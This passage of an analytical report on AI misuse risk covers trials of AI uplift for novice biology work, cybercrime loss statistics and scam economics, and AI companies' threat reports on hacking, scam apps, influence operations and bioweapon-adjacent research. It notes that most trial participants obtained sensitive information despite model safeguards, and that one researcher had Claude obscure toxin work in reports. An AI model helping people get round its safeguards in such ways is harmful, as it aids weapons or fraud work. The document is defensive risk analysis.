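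AI made no significant difference to the main result, which was whether people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks and got further through the procedures. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

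So few people finished that, even if AI had doubled the odds of success on the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect. Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI made people 1.3 times as likely to complete the core ones, with a 95 percent interval of 0.7 to 2.35.

Applying a 1.3-fold increase to everyone without a biology PhD in Righetti's rounded inputs would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.17 to 0.19 percent. A 2.35-fold increase would raise it to 0.24 percent, still far below the 1.4 percent in his AI scenario. The models of mid-2025 therefore probably added little to this risk by helping novices in the laboratory. The trial didn't test how much they helped specialists.

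*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). Participants did no laboratory work. They worked on biology problems on a computer, some of which took up to 13 hours. AI models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices weren't getting everything the models could offer. Nearly 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

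The two results are compatible because Zhang's trial, like Anthropic's test of weapons planning, measured only what people could work out on paper. METR (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, yet access to o3 and similar models didn't help novices finish the core laboratory tasks.

Experts had expected AI to have a much bigger effect in the laboratory. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a survey in which 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists predicted the outcome. Hong and colleagues report that forecasters expected 27 percent of the AI group and 12 percent of the internet group to finish. They overestimated both groups, the AI group by a wide margin. Growing cells, which experts had expected to be hard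 for beginners, turned out to be fairly easy. Righetti's estimates of laboratory success rely on similar judgements, so they could be too high or too low.

AI may now be able to help more than the trial found, because the models it used are more than a year old and newer ones are much more capable. Participants were also new to using AI for laboratory work, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. But success was easier for them than it would be for an attacker, because they were paid, worked in a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to hide what they were doing. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* concludes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate AI's real effect, and recommends running a new one every six months or so.

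Research has struggled to keep up with AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 meeting where a participant observed that studies then shaping policy had come out in 2024 and had tested models from 2022. The Federation warns against assuming that impressive answers from AI lead to real-world ability, or that today's obstacles will last.

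### Objections to estimating the risk

Critics of terrorism risk models object that terrorists make choices, unlike machines that break down at random. In 2008 a committee of the US National Academies reviewed the Department of Homeland Security's bioterrorism model and advised the department to fix serious flaws in the model before relying on it. One of its main complaints was that the model assigned fixed probabilities to terrorists' decisions, although terrorists can study a country's defences and change their plans.

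Suppose attackers have two routes to a weapon, each with a 10 percent chance of success, and half of them use each. A new safeguard cuts the chance on one route to 2 percent. If the attackers learn of the safeguard and all take the other route, their chance of success is still 10 percent. A model with fixed probabilities would predict an average of 6 percent, because it would assume that half of them still use each route.

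Righetti's model also can't predict how attackers would respond to a new safeguard, because he uses fixed attempt rates and changes them by hand for each scenario. The complaint that such models are too complex to check applies less to his, since it has only six inputs and a critic can replace any of them and see how the result changes.

Another problem with multiplying the success rates of many steps is that the steps may not be independent. Someone persistent and skilled enough to succeed in the laboratory is more likely to overcome the practical obstacles too, so multiplying the average rates will underestimate the risk from such people. Righetti warned his reviewers about this and raised some of his own estimates to allow for it, using judgement rather than a formula.

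The most basic objection is that nobody can estimate the attempt rate. Analysts using similar models of nuclear terrorism have reached very different conclusions, and forecasts of rare events are hard to check. In a 2005 survey organised by Senator Richard Lugar, experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50 percent, a forecast that could not have been proved wrong whether or not an attack happened.

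This is a strong argument against treating 0.15 percent or 1.0 percent as a measurement. Righetti's own 90 percent intervals for the attempt rates of PhDs and science graduates each span a factor of 100, and he doubts that further research will narrow them much. But the argument doesn't show that the rate is negligible, because a rate we don't know could be high or low.

Some of the uncertainty is easier to reduce than the rest. Repeated trials can track how much AI helps novices, and security agencies may know of plots that never became public. Experts Righetti consulted about ricin believe the true number of would-be users is more than 30 times the official count. If they are right, unpublished police and intelligence records could change estimates of willingness more than another survey of forecasters would.

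## How much harm does crime for profit do, and what limits it?

Crimes for profit are common enough for police and banks to count. Victims reported losing $20.9 billion to internet crime in 2025, up 26 percent from 2024, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). The total comes from just over a million complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, so it leaves out losses that were never reported there.

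### What the official figures count

Fraud accounts for about 85 percent of the losses reported to the FBI. The table shows some of the main crimes, with averages calculated from the totals. In business email compromise, a criminal poses as an executive or supplier and gets a company to send money to the wrong account.

| Crime | Complaints | Reported losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | $8.6 billion | $119,000 |
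| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3.0 billion | $123,000 |
| Fake technical support | 47,794 | $2.1 billion | $45,000 |
| Romance fraud | 23,159 | $929 million | $40,000 |
| Phishing | 191,561 | $216 million | $1,100 |
| Extortion | 89,129 | $122 million | $1,400 |
| Ransomware | 3,611 | $32 million | $9,000 |

The ransomware figure is far too low. The FBI says it normally excludes lost business, wages, equipment and the cost of outside help, and that some victims report no amount. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, found about $820 million in ransom payments worldwide in 2025, according to The Defiant's *Ransomware Payments Topped $800 Million in 2025*. That was 8 percent less than in 2024, although the number of claimed attacks rose by about half.

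The share of ransoms that victims paid fell to 28 percent (TodayOnChain, *Ransomware Revenue Declines for Second Year Despite 50% Surge in Attacks*), while the median payment rose 368 percent (Bashir, 2026). The ransom total is probably an underestimate, because blockchain analysts report only what they can prove with more than 99 percent accuracy (Marrinan, 2026, *Crypto crime, caveats & clarity*). It also counts only ransoms, which can be a small part of the damage.

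British figures come from banks and card companies rather than from victims. Criminals stole £1.28 billion through payment fraud in 2025, up 4 percent, according to FStech's *UK fraud losses rise to £1.28bn despite reforms* (2026). Unauthorised fraud, which is mostly card fraud, fell 5 percent to £703 million. Losses from payments that victims were tricked into making rose 19 percent to £576 million. The industry prevented another £1.68 billion of fraud, Payment Expert (2026) reports.

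The number of British fraud cases rose 11 percent to 4.06 million, but one victim can account for several cases because the trade body UK Finance (2026) counts each defrauded card or account separately. In Ireland, the value of fraudulent payments rose 27 percent to €179 million, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Payment fraud increases by 27% to reach €179 million in 2025* (2026). The number of fraudulent payments there barely changed, and about one in 10,000 payments was fraudulent.

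Financial loss is also a poor measure of the harm done by some of these crimes, such as sextortion, in which criminals threaten to publish sexual images of the victim. The FBI received more than 75,000 submissions about sextortion. More than 11,000 came from people under 20, who lost an average of about $115, a figure that doesn't include the fear the threats caused.

### Why surveys can exaggerate losses

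Since many victims never complain, researchers often use surveys to estimate total losses. In *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, two Microsoft researchers, Florêncio and Herley (2011), showed that a single answer can badly distort these estimates. In a survey of 1,000 people meant to represent 200 million, each answer stands for 200,000 people. If one person claims to have lost $50,000, the estimated national loss rises by $10 billion.

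A larger sample reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. *A Large-Scale Measurement of Cybercrime Against Individuals* (Breen, Herley and Redmiles, 2022) surveyed 11,953 Americans, and the same $50,000 answer there would still add about $840 million to the national estimate.

Errors in surveys of crime losses don't cancel out, because respondents can exaggerate a loss without limit but can't report a loss below zero. In an American survey of identity theft, the researchers discarded two doubtful answers that would have added $37.3 billion to the estimate and tripled it. Surveys can also overcount victims of rare crimes. If one respondent in 200 is a victim and one in 100 invents a loss, most of the reported victims aren't victims.

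Even an honest, representative sample can miss most of the losses, because a few victims suffer so much of the total and the sample may include none of them. In older FBI complaint data, the mean loss was $5,580 and the median was $575. Florêncio and Herley calculate that if losses follow a Pareto curve, a standard model for very unequal quantities such as wealth, this gap between mean and median implies that the top 1 percent of victims bear 78 percent of the losses.

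The FBI's annual total avoids the worst of these errors because it adds up the losses claimed in complaints without scaling them to the whole population, so a false claim of $50,000 adds only $50,000.

### The cost of defence

Stolen money is only one of the costs of cybercrime. Anderson, Barton and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime*, separated four quantities:

- **Criminal revenue** is what the criminals take in.
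- **Direct losses** are what victims suffer, including stolen money and the time spent repairing the damage.
- **Indirect losses** fall on society more widely, for instance when people stop trusting online banking.
- **Defence costs** pay for prevention, such as spam filters, fraud detection and police work.

The cost of cybercrime to society is the sum of direct losses, indirect losses and spending on defence. Criminals' revenue is usually much smaller than that sum. One network of hijacked computers sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 and earned its owners about $2.7 million, while the world probably spent more than $1 billion on preventing spam.

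The team repeated the exercise in *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019) and found much the same pattern. Traditional offences that had moved online, such as tax and welfare fraud, cost a typical citizen a few hundred dollars a year. Payment fraud cost tens of dollars, and new computer crimes only tens of cents. Citizens paid tens of dollars for defence against the last two types.

These estimates predate generative AI, but the low figure for new crimes is still plausible as a measure of criminal revenue. The $820 million in ransoms comes to about ten cents for each of the world's 8 billion people. But if AI makes attacks more frequent, the cost to society could rise even if criminals earn no more, because companies would also have to block the attempts that fail.

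Anderson and colleagues concluded that societies should spend less on antivirus software and firewalls and more on catching criminals. They had argued in 2012 that a few gangs were behind many incidents. If that is still true, helping the police find one gang may prevent more crime than making a chatbot slightly harder for everyone to misuse.

### Why most people are never attacked

Most people take few security precautions and still escape serious harm. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2014), Herley attributes this to attackers' costs, since an attack for money is worthwhile only if the average gain, counting failed attempts, exceeds the average cost. This is a narrower version of the comparison in Becker's model of crime.

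Some attacks are cheap to scale. Sending a scam email to two million people costs barely more than sending it to one million, so a criminal can target everyone. But such attacks are easy to notice, and they attract defenders and competing criminals.

Other attacks require labour for each victim, so attacking twice as many people costs about twice as much. In romance fraud, for example, someone has to keep up a conversation with each victim. Much investment fraud requires similar labour. According to the FBI, criminal organisations in Southeast Asia run most cryptocurrency investment scams and use trafficked people as forced labour. Victims lost $7.2 billion to these scams in 2025.

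Criminals who attack for profit need to find good targets without spending much on bad ones. Suppose one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and the criminal needs one attack in 20 to pay off. Herley shows that the criminal must then find a visible sign that is 500 times as common among good targets as among everyone else. Few signs are that informative, so the criminal never contacts most of the people who would have fallen for the scam.

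That is also why many clever attacks hardly ever happen. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) points out that a few people may use their dog's name as their bank password, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the accounts would yield. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* argues that criminals who put effort into each victim need victims who are visibly much richer than average.

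In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012), Herley argues that scammers can profit from sending an obviously implausible email. Sceptical people ignore it, so the scammers spend time only on those most likely to pay.

Software flaws follow a similar pattern. According to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026), the security firm VulnCheck had counted more than 100,000 flaws published in 2026 by mid-November, and attackers had exploited about 1.4 percent of them. Attackers may not need the rest, since a gang that can exploit one flaw at thousands of companies has little reason to work on another. Some flaws may also be hard to exploit, or may affect software that few people use.

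The percentage of published flaws that attackers exploit is a poor guide to total harm, though. If it stays the same while the number of published flaws doubles, attackers are exploiting twice as many. The operators of Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, refuse to calculate it. They note that published flaws have increased partly because more organisations can now register them, which has no effect on how many flaws attackers exploit.

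### How cheaper attacks reach poorer victims

Suppose a swindler can approach any of a million people, and a long conversation with each one costs $50 in labour. Two percent of those approached will pay, and the swindler gives 20 percent of the proceeds to whoever moves the money. The average return per person approached is therefore 1.6 percent of what a victim would lose. Suppose an AI system then takes over most of the conversation and cuts the cost to $5.

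| What a victim would lose | People in this group | Profit per approach at $50 | Profit per approach at $5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 10,000 | $270 | $315 |
| $5,000 | 90,000 | $30 | $75 |
| $1,000 | 300,000 | −$34 | $11 |
| $200 | 600,000 | −$46.80 | −$1.80 |

When each approach costs the swindler $50, a person is worth approaching only if they would lose at least $3,125. At $5, the minimum is about $313. If the swindler can tell the groups apart, this drop in cost raises the number of victims from 2,000 to 8,000 and their total losses from $13 million to $19 million. The average loss falls from $6,500 to about $2,400, but the swindler's profit more than doubles, from $5.4 million to $13.2 million.

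The change is larger if the swindler can't tell who has money. The average return is about $17 per person approached, so the swindler approaches no one when each approach costs $50 and everyone when it costs $5. At $5 there are 20,000 victims, who lose $21.4 million in total. Of these victims, 12,000 are from the poorest group, whom the swindler would have skipped if it were possible to identify them.

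This calculation assumes that people remain as easy to fool as before. If they became warier and only 0.5 percent paid, targeting someone would be worthwhile only if that person had at least $1,250 to lose. A swindler who could tell the groups apart would then again ignore those with $1,000 to lose.

British card fraud fits the model in one respect, since criminals made more successful attempts but took less in total. But any kind of automation could produce that pattern, and so could better fraud detection that stops the larger thefts. By contrast, losses from payments that victims made themselves rose 19 percent.

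### Turning access into money

Stealing a password is often easier than profiting from it. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so thieves recruit "money mules" to receive the stolen money and send it on in a way that can't be reversed. Herley writes that a mule is useful only once or twice before the transfers start to fail. The supply of mules therefore limits this kind of theft more than the supply of passwords does.

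In the example above, suppose the swindler could collect only 3,000 payments. After costs fell, the best plan would be to take money from all 2,000 richer victims and 1,000 of the others. Total losses would rise from $13 million to $14 million, rather than to $19 million.

Banks and police can tighten this bottleneck. In 2025, an FBI team handled 3,900 cases of attempted theft worth $1.16 billion and froze $679 million of that money, according to Security Point Break (2026). Someone had raised the alarm early enough in these cases for the team to try to freeze the money, so the 58 percent success rate doesn't apply to fraud in general.

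Cryptocurrency has weakened the bottleneck since Herley wrote, because victims can send it directly to a criminal and no bank can reverse the payment. Complaints that mention cryptocurrency account for $11.4 billion of the losses reported to the FBI, more than half the total. Cryptocurrency also lets ransomware gangs collect millions of dollars from a company on another continent.

### Does wanting money limit the damage?

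An extortionist has good reasons for restraint. The victim must survive to pay and must believe that paying will solve the problem. Once the threat is frightening enough to make the victim pay, more destruction earns nothing and may attract the attention of a powerful government.

The attack on Colonial Pipeline in May 2021 shows how that attention can hurt a gang. The company shut down a pipeline that carries nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast, and drivers queued for petrol. Colonial paid DarkSide, the gang responsible, about $4.4 million, and US authorities later recovered roughly half. DarkSide said it wanted money and hadn't meant to cause trouble for society. It promised to check its partners' targets more carefully, then said within days it was closing.

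Extortionists don't suffer the damage they do to everyone else, so it matters to them only if it affects the ransom or their chance of getting caught. More damage can raise the ransom. A hospital whose patients are in danger, for example, is under more pressure to pay than a furniture shop.

In February 2024, criminals working with the BlackCat gang attacked Change Healthcare, which processes payments and insurance claims for much of the American health system. Pharmacies couldn't process prescriptions normally, and many clinics went unpaid for weeks. The parent company, UnitedHealth, paid a ransom of $22 million and estimated that the attack cost it about $3.1 billion that year, roughly 140 times the ransom.

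Government pressure may even have made BlackCat more dangerous. The FBI had seized some of the gang's websites two months earlier. BlackCat's administrator then encouraged its partners to attack hospitals, according to an advisory from US agencies. So although pressure can deter a gang that hopes to stay in business, it can also provoke one that thinks it has little left to lose.

Ransomware has probably killed people too. McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, in *Hacked to Pieces?* (2023), matched attacks on American hospitals with insurance records from Medicare, which mainly covers people over 65. Among patients already in hospital when an attack began, the death rate rose by more than a third. They estimated that attacks between 2016 and 2021 killed 42 to 67 Medicare patients. The total would be higher if other patients also died. The estimate is statistical, so it doesn't identify which patients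 would have lived without the attacks.

Individual deaths are much harder to attribute. A woman died in Germany in 2020 after an attack on a Düsseldorf hospital forced her ambulance to go elsewhere, but prosecutors couldn't show that the delay had killed her. After a 2024 attack on a company that ran blood tests for London hospitals, one hospital trust found that a long wait for a result had contributed to a patient's death. In both cases, the attackers showed no sign of wanting to kill anyone.

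NotPetya did more financial damage than any of these attacks, but it wasn't a crime for profit. Russian military hackers released it in Ukraine in 2017, disguised as ransomware, and it spread by itself to companies around the world. The White House put the damage at more than $10 billion. Anderson and colleagues noted that researchers have to decide whether such side effects of state attacks count as cybercrime. NotPetya is still relevant to severity because it shows how much damage self-spreading software can do once its makers lose control of it.

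A profit motive wouldn't necessarily prevent that kind of accident. The WannaCry ransomware, which the US and British governments blamed on North Korea, demanded only a few hundred dollars per computer. It too spread by itself, and in 2017 it disrupted about a third of hospital trusts in England.

Cyber losses have a heavy tail, with a few huge events accounting for much of the total. Sasha Romanosky, a researcher at RAND, found in 2016 that the median data breach in his records cost a company about $170,000, while the average was nearly $6 million. If the losses follow a lognormal curve, that gap implies that the costliest 1 percent of breaches account for about 60 percent of the total. The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2024 that the size of the most extreme losses had more than quadrupled since 2017, to $2.5 billion.

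Totals from a quiet year can therefore understate expected harm. One $3 billion attack every four years would average $750 million a year, nearly as much as all the ransom payments Chainalysis found in 2025.

The Change Healthcare and NotPetya attacks exceeded the $1 billion threshold in California's law but fell far below the hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The estimated hospital deaths came from many separate attacks, so the law's single-incident clause would exclude them. The profit motive makes deliberate mass killing unlikely, but it doesn't keep the damage small when a gang attacks something that millions of people depend on.

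### How much does AI add?

The best measured figure for AI fraud comes from the FBI. In 2025 it received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, or 4.3 percent of all reported losses. Investment fraud accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses, and business email compromise for $30 million. Sixteen ransomware complaints mentioned AI, but none listed a loss.

This figure could be too low or too high. The FBI points out that many victims don't realise they were talking to a chatbot or looking at a faked video. But a complaint counts if it merely mentions AI, so the figure could include someone who invested in a fake "AI trading" company even if the swindlers never used AI.

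The $893 million figure also doesn't measure how much AI added to losses, because some of these victims would have lost their money to scams that didn't use AI. Reported losses of all kinds rose by about $4.3 billion between 2024 and 2025, so even if AI had caused all of those victims' losses, it would account for only about a fifth of the increase.

Larger estimates usually rely on assumptions about unreported crime. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports that the Consumer Federation of America put the true cost of online scams and crimes to Americans in 2025 at $148.2 billion, including $6.3 billion for AI fraud. Both figures are about 7.1 times the FBI's. The AI estimate therefore appears to be the FBI's AI figure multiplied by the same factor as the total, and it adds no separate evidence about how often criminals use AI.

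Claims about trends can be even weaker. Tennant (2026), in *UK fraud losses close to £1.3bn, reveals new report*, attributes the growing scale and sophistication of British fraud largely to AI, citing growth in investment, purchase and romance scams. That growth doesn't show how many of the scammers used AI or how much they would have stolen without it.

The evidence on intrusion is better for how people find security flaws than for how much damage attackers do with them. According to Cornelißen, a VulnCheck researcher told The Register that AI-assisted searching accounts for most of the surge in published flaws. In the first half of 2026, attackers exploited 14 (1.3 percent) of the 1,061 flaws that VulnCheck (2026) attributed to AI-assisted discovery, about the same share as for flaws in general.

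The finding suggests that AI-discovered flaws aren't unusually attractive to attackers, but it doesn't measure how much AI helps criminals. They could use AI to exploit a flaw that a human found, or to write the emails that get them into a company. A VulnCheck researcher said in July that AI was so far helping people find flaws more than exploit them (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*).

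VulnCheck sells information about software flaws, so it could benefit from making the threat look large, but the exploitation rate it reports is low. The FBI has no such commercial interest, but its annual report gives no AI figures for 2023 or 2024, so its data can't yet show how quickly AI fraud is growing.

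## What misuse have AI companies and governments observed?

Several AI companies publish threat reports on the misuse they have stopped. These reports are some of the best public evidence of who misuses AI models and why. The companies can read what a criminal asked a model to do, though they usually can't see how the scheme continues outside their service. Police statistics record what victims lost but seldom show whether the criminal used AI.

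Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases fall into seven areas: hacking, influence operations (covert attempts to sway public opinion), surveillance, scams, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation, in which a rival uses a model's answers to train its own model without permission. Anthropic chose the cases as "the most notable and novel" it had found and warns that they aren't typical.

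### Four cases with different motives

| Who | What they wanted | Scale | Known damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian spies | Military and diplomatic secrets, mostly about Ukraine | More than 20 organisations targeted | Stolen email, drone designs and over 300,000 national identity records |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group | Ransoms, and data to sell | One breach exposed about 200 client companies, another exposed thousands | Over a terabyte of data from one victim, including millions of payment card records |
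| A French-speaking hacktivist | To expose supporters of a political movement | 42 targets, at least 14 of them breached | About 140,000 records with people's political opinions from one platform |
| A Chinese app studio | Payments from lonely people | At least 25,000 users in two weeks | Total payments unknown |

The studio ran more than 20 dating apps, where about three-quarters of the profiles were AI characters that it passed off as real people. Claude wrote roughly 2.36 million messages in those two weeks, or up to 94 for each user. This is volume uplift, because AI took over the conversations. The studio still hired people for live video calls, which Claude couldn't make.

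The hacktivist combined stolen records into a search engine where anyone could look up a supporter of the movement by name. That can endanger people even if nobody loses money, so financial loss is a poor measure of some harms.

All three hacking operations used AI in similar ways and attacked many victims at once. Anthropic concludes that the main difference between state and criminal groups is "no longer sophistication but intent". If that is right, safety frameworks largely leave out the main difference, because they describe attackers mostly by their skill and resources. A gang and a spy agency with the same AI tools could be equally capable but do very different kinds of damage. In one of the ShinyHunters cases, the hackers claimed they could control the current in car chargers at people's homes. An extortionist would use such access to demand money, while a saboteur might use it to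 cause damage.

Anthropic also warns against treating an operation as more harmful because AI ran more of it. In several of the most serious breaches, a person directed every step. Automation mainly changes the resources an attacker needs.

Six of the cases involve conventional weapons, or the supplies and intelligence behind them, and don't fit neatly under crime, espionage or protest. In one, a group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success. It wanted weapons for war, a motive that gets little attention in a debate focused on lone terrorists and fraudsters.

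### What the five biological cases were

Anthropic describes five cases in which people used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. To its knowledge, no company had published such evidence before. The cases were:

- A request for help with a grant application to study changes that could make the chikungunya virus, which mosquitoes carry, spread more easily and evade immunity. A military institute was to carry out the work. Anthropic's filters blocked the request, which came through a service used by dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude.
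- A researcher who spent several weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The filters restricted this work to Anthropic's weakest models, and Anthropic judged the help to be mainly clerical.
- A grant application on how poxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade the immune system. Claude drafted the whole application in about an hour. The filters allowed it because the research focused on weakening the virus.
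- A researcher who catalogued animal venoms and built a system for designing related molecules. The stated goal was new painkillers and other medicines, but some of the molecules could cause paralysis.
- A researcher who redesigned toxins on a computer for a national research programme, and told Claude to keep descriptions of them vague in progress reports.

Anthropic writes that these people are working scientists and that it does not assert they intended harm. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* describes them as researchers who used AI "to develop biological weapons", which is more than Anthropic claimed.

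The scientists' secrecy is weaker evidence of bad intent than it may seem, because anyone in a country that Anthropic doesn't serve has to hide their location to use Claude, even for vaccine research. The deliberately vague progress reports are more suspicious, though a researcher might also be vague to protect a discovery.

Even knowing a scientist's own motive might not reveal whether their work serves a weapons programme. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive science. The intent that matters in such a programme is that of the people running it, who may never use a chatbot themselves.

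None of the five cases involves an amateur planning to start an epidemic, the threat behind much of the frameworks' concern about known weapons. They are closer to Anthropic's other worry, that well-resourced groups could develop new weapons. But the five are only examples, so they don't rule out an attempt by an amateur. Anthropic says it would alert the authorities to users who obviously want to cause harm, and it might have good reasons not to publish such a case.

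Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, although some could also have harmful uses. The search is more informative than the five cases because it includes some innocent activity. It still doesn't give an attempt rate, because Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 35, if any, were attempts to make a weapon.

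### A study of 832 banned accounts

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) describe in full Anthropic's study of 832 accounts the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each account had done and matched those actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' techniques, which produced 13,873 observations.

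They then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of three parts: the threat the person poses, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible damage. Guru and colleagues add the parts, rather than multiplying them as in the expected-harm formula, because they want to notice cases such as an inexperienced user who produces dangerous software by accident. Adding makes sense for deciding which accounts to investigate, but a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a higher probability of harm.

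Technical skill was a poor predictor of the rest of the score. The correlation between them was 0.28, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so skill explained only about 8 percent of the variation. The number of techniques a person used was no better a predictor. The highest-scoring people all used AI for hands-on work inside a victim's network. The 54 accounts that used it to move from one machine to another averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for the whole group.

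Two features of the study's method may have skewed these results. The scoring gives extra weight to techniques like moving between machines, so people who use them may score high partly because of that weighting. Guru and colleagues also included only accounts that had left enough detail to analyse. If unskilled people who got nowhere left too little detail, the unskilled people in the study would be unusually successful ones, and skill would seem less important than it is.

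The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. They also write that the number of people using AI for cyberattacks is growing, but they support this with percentages, which can rise even if the number of attackers stays the same or falls.

The study also suggests that Anthropic's more dramatic cases are not typical. AI ran or coordinated most of the cyber operations in the company's September report, but only 6.5 percent of the study's 832 accounts used it to move between machines in a network, while 69 percent used it to develop tools such as malicious software. Attackers' use of AI may have changed, since the September cases are more recent, but part of the difference surely comes from Anthropic's decision to publish the cases it found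 most novel.

Guru and colleagues analysed the accounts by technique, skill and risk rather than by motive. A count of how many account holders sought money, secrets or political influence would have been more useful for judging the frameworks' assumptions than another measure of skill.

### What OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have found

OpenAI has found misuse motivated by profit and by politics. *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT for scams involving fake investments, romances, gambling sites and police fines. The network may have contacted hundreds of people. Its members discussed victims who had lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI couldn't verify these losses and doesn't know the total.

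Some of the network's messages mentioned debts, detention and attempts to escape, which suggested that its workers were victims of trafficking. A person who types scam messages under threat has a different motive from the boss who profits, but a warning from a chatbot is unlikely to change what either does.

Several other cases had political motives. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described accounts promoting a supposed expert institute in Israel. In October, the company's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* described one Russian and one Iranian operation that used fake journalists and a fake research centre. According to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), the Russian operation mainly aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. It recruited local researchers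 who apparently did not know who they were working for.

A large operation doesn't always have much effect. In one of Anthropic's cases, a French advertising agency ran about 70 fake news sites and published at least 8,913 articles, most of which attracted little visible interest. The agency changed its politics to suit whoever was paying, so its own motive was money, though its clients presumably wanted influence. An investigator could reasonably classify the case under either motive.

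In May, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described hackers moving from early experiments with AI to "industrial-scale" use. Google had also found, for the first time, an attacker with a working exploit that it believes AI helped develop. The exploit targeted a previously unknown software flaw. The attacker planned to use it widely, but Google thinks its discovery of the plan may have prevented that. *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle* (Larsen, 2026), by a member of the Google team, identifies the attacker as a cybercriminal.

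By September, Google was warning that AI gave attackers with few resources the reach of a state (Townsend, 2026, *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*). In November, it described a shift towards autonomous attacks in *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026). That announcement also promotes a Google security product, so the company has a commercial reason to emphasise the danger, but Anthropic's cases are consistent with the warning.

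Microsoft has also investigated some of the same activity. According to Anthropic, Microsoft published a report in July 2026 on a method the Russian spies used to steal information through hotel internet services. Such overlap makes a case more credible, but it also means that adding up the companies' cases would count some attackers twice.

### Government warnings in autumn 2026

In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. The agency considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not a new kind of attack. It thought good security practice would prevent nearly all of those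 it had seen.

Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026). At that pace, October would have had about 1,600 reports, at least eight times the spring level. Observers suspect AI was involved in many of these breaches, but the total doesn't measure how many. A single flaw in widely used software could also produce hundreds of reports at once.

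On 5 December, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, as Newsweek reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks...* (2026). An attack on critical infrastructure, such as power or water services, could do much more damage than an ordinary data theft. But the choice of target doesn't reveal the motive. An extortionist might attack a power company because it has to keep running, while a foreign state might want access for use in a future war.

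These warnings don't depend on what one AI company can see, so they make it likely that AI-assisted intrusion really increased in the autumn. But none of them includes a count of AI-assisted attacks or a breakdown by motive.

### Why the cases don't give a base rate

Threat reports describe a few events but not the population they come from, so readers can't calculate a base rate from them. For example, Anthropic's September report has five case studies in biology and one of a scam, but this doesn't show that biological misuse is five times as common as fraud.

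Companies also find more misuse where they look harder. Suppose 1,000 fraudsters and 100 spies use a company's model, and the company catches 5 percent of the fraudsters and 50 percent of the spies. It will ban 50 of each, so the two will look equally common in its records even though fraudsters outnumber spies ten to one.

The real cases show signs of this bias. OpenAI began investigating the Cambodian network after a tip from WhatsApp, and Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from outside investigators. In the venom and toxin cases, Anthropic's biological filters let most of the work through, and the company banned the accounts for breaking its location rules. A scientist doing the same work in a country where Anthropic sells Claude would not have broken those rules and might never have come to the company's attention.

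Counts of banned accounts also don't measure how many offenders there were or how much harm they did. One person in Bangladesh used 29 accounts to produce fake news, while the poxvirus application came from a single account that a reseller had shared among more than a dozen customers. An account used to write a few scam letters counts as much as one used to rob a thousand companies.

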